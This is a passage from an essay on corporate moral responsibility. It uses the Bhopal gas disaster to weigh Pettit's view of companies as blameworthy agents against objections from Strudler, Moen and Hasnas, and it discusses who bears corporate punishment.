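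A critic can also deny that there was ever a fixed amount of blame to share out. If a bridge collapses because of a flaw that no engineer could have detected, nobody is at fault, however many people die. Pettit can answer that people at Union Carbide did detect the flaws at Bhopal. If one owner had known everything that the company learned from its manuals, inspectors and workers, and had still turned off the refrigeration, we would blame him severely. Dividing that knowledge among many people doesn't make the deaths unpreventable. But this comparison, like Mihailis Diamantis's proposal about jurors, treats a divided company as one person, and the division may be what excuses it.

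In *Against Corporate Responsibility*, Lars Moen gives individuals more of the blame because they control how their group forms its attitudes. He has votes in mind, but his point could extend to the people who decide how a company divides its work. A director who has safety reports sent to somebody with no budget is to blame for that arrangement, even if she never reads a report. This fills part of Pettit's gap, though the argument is weaker if the arrangement developed over fifteen years under several sets of managers, as it may have at Bhopal.

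### Whether blaming the company adds anything

Alan Strudler would go further and say that once the guilty people have answered for the harm, the company has nothing left to answer for. He argues that if the company is only its managers, as he said of Volkswagen, blaming it adds nothing to blaming them. If it also includes the ordinary staff, we are blaming people who did nothing wrong. At Bhopal, these would include the trade unionists who tried to warn everyone.

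The second half of the dilemma assumes that blame for a group spreads to its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes four ways the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought a group could be responsible. In one, the group is liable although some members are not at fault, which is roughly how absolute liability works. In two others, every member is at fault. In the fourth, the most disputed, the fault belongs to the group and not to each member. If such fault is possible, we can say Union Carbide ran its safety inspections badly without blaming the man on hunger strike at its gate.

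The company could also do things that no executive could, such as pay $470 million or change how often it inspected all its plants. Union Carbide still exists, while Anderson died in 2014 without standing trial, and one of the eight executives whom the court convicted was already dead. Strudler can accept most of this. He already allows payment to come from a company's funds, and a government can order a company to clean up a site or repair a flare without blaming it. He would say that we need the company's money and cooperation, and that blame adds nothing to either.

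Blame might add a demand that the company admit it was wrong. A settlement can leave that out, as the one in 1989 did. Anderson could have apologised for himself without committing Union Carbide to anything. An admission by the company would be on record the next time a manager proposed turning off a refrigeration unit, and other people could hold the company to it. Pettit thinks a company is an agent because it can make commitments like this. Strudler could call the admission a useful promise about safety, which a regulator could demand without mentioning guilt. But it would be odd for the promise to leave out the company's earlier wrongdoing.

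Strudler also argues against convicting a company as a way of condemning guilty people whom nobody can identify. A guilty verdict against a company, he says, literally condemns only the company, and if we mean it as shorthand for condemning those people, everyone can interpret it differently. This is a good objection to a bare verdict with a fine, but a weaker one if the court also publishes its reasons, because the judges can name the policy at fault and explain which people could have changed it.

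### Who bears the punishment

Punishing a company hurts innocent people, as jailing a father hurts his children. The comparison is weaker if a company can't feel anything, because the father suffers too, whereas only other people would suffer from the company's punishment.

A corporate fine falls on whoever owns the company when it is paid, which can produce odd results, as Union Carbide India shows. In 1984, the Indian government and its banks were among the shareholders, so a fine at that time would have fallen partly on the state that imposed it. Macleod explains that Union Carbide sold its stake in 1994 and that the money went to found a hospital in Bhopal. The owners who bore the cost of the 2010 fine had therefore bought a company whose plant had closed long before. If Dow ever has to pay for Union Carbide's crimes, most of its shareholders will have had no connection with either company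 in 1984.

Strudler thinks it is fair for shareholders to bear the cost of compensation because they accept some risk when they invest. Somebody who buys shares in a company with an unresolved court case can also offer less for them. This is a good reason why shareholders may have to pay for harm, but it doesn't show that they deserve to lose the money. A fine on top of compensation needs further justification, such as deterrence.

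Staff are in a worse position, since few can demand higher wages to compensate for the risk that the company will collapse. The workers at Bhopal lost their jobs when the plant closed, and Macleod notes that the settlement did not take this into account. Hasnas (2012) concludes that it is ethically acceptable to attribute moral responsibility to companies only if doing so has no practical significance, which would mean we may blame Union Carbide only if nobody suffers as a result.

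That seems too strict, because almost anything we do to a company harms somebody. Closing a dangerous plant puts people out of work even if nobody is to blame for the danger. The complaint is most convincing against fines whose only purpose is to make the company suffer. It is weaker against a court order that makes the company replace its alarms or report to an outside inspector. The money spent on these measures at least goes towards preventing another leak, and the staff are often the first people a leak would kill.

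### Evidence that would bear on the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what happened at Bhopal. Better records of who ordered the refrigeration off, and what that person had read, would show how much blame individuals could bear. If one manager had seen the 1982 report and the manuals and gave the order anyway, the company may have little left to answer for. If the reports went to one office and the order came from another, Pettit's argument is stronger. Records of what happened to the inspectors' recommendations would be the best test of whether Union Carbide could act on its own judgments. Much of this evidence is probably unavailable, since Macleod says nobody carried out a thorough independent investigation at the time.

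Two people could agree on every fact about the hose, the budget and the reports and still disagree about whether any blame remains when everyone involved has a fair excuse.

Researchers could more easily study whether blaming companies does any good. They could compare similar plants in countries that prosecute both companies and managers with plants in countries that prosecute only managers, or follow plants before and after the law changes. They would have to count small leaks and overdue repairs, because major accidents are too rare to be a useful measure. Macleod herself would like decision-makers to have a personal stake in safety, and points out that Alfred Nobel made his managers live in the middle of his explosives factories. If plants became safer when managers faced prison, but did not improve further when the company also faced trial, Strudler's objection would look much stronger.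 Researchers could also check whether prosecutors who can charge a company charge fewer of the people who run it.
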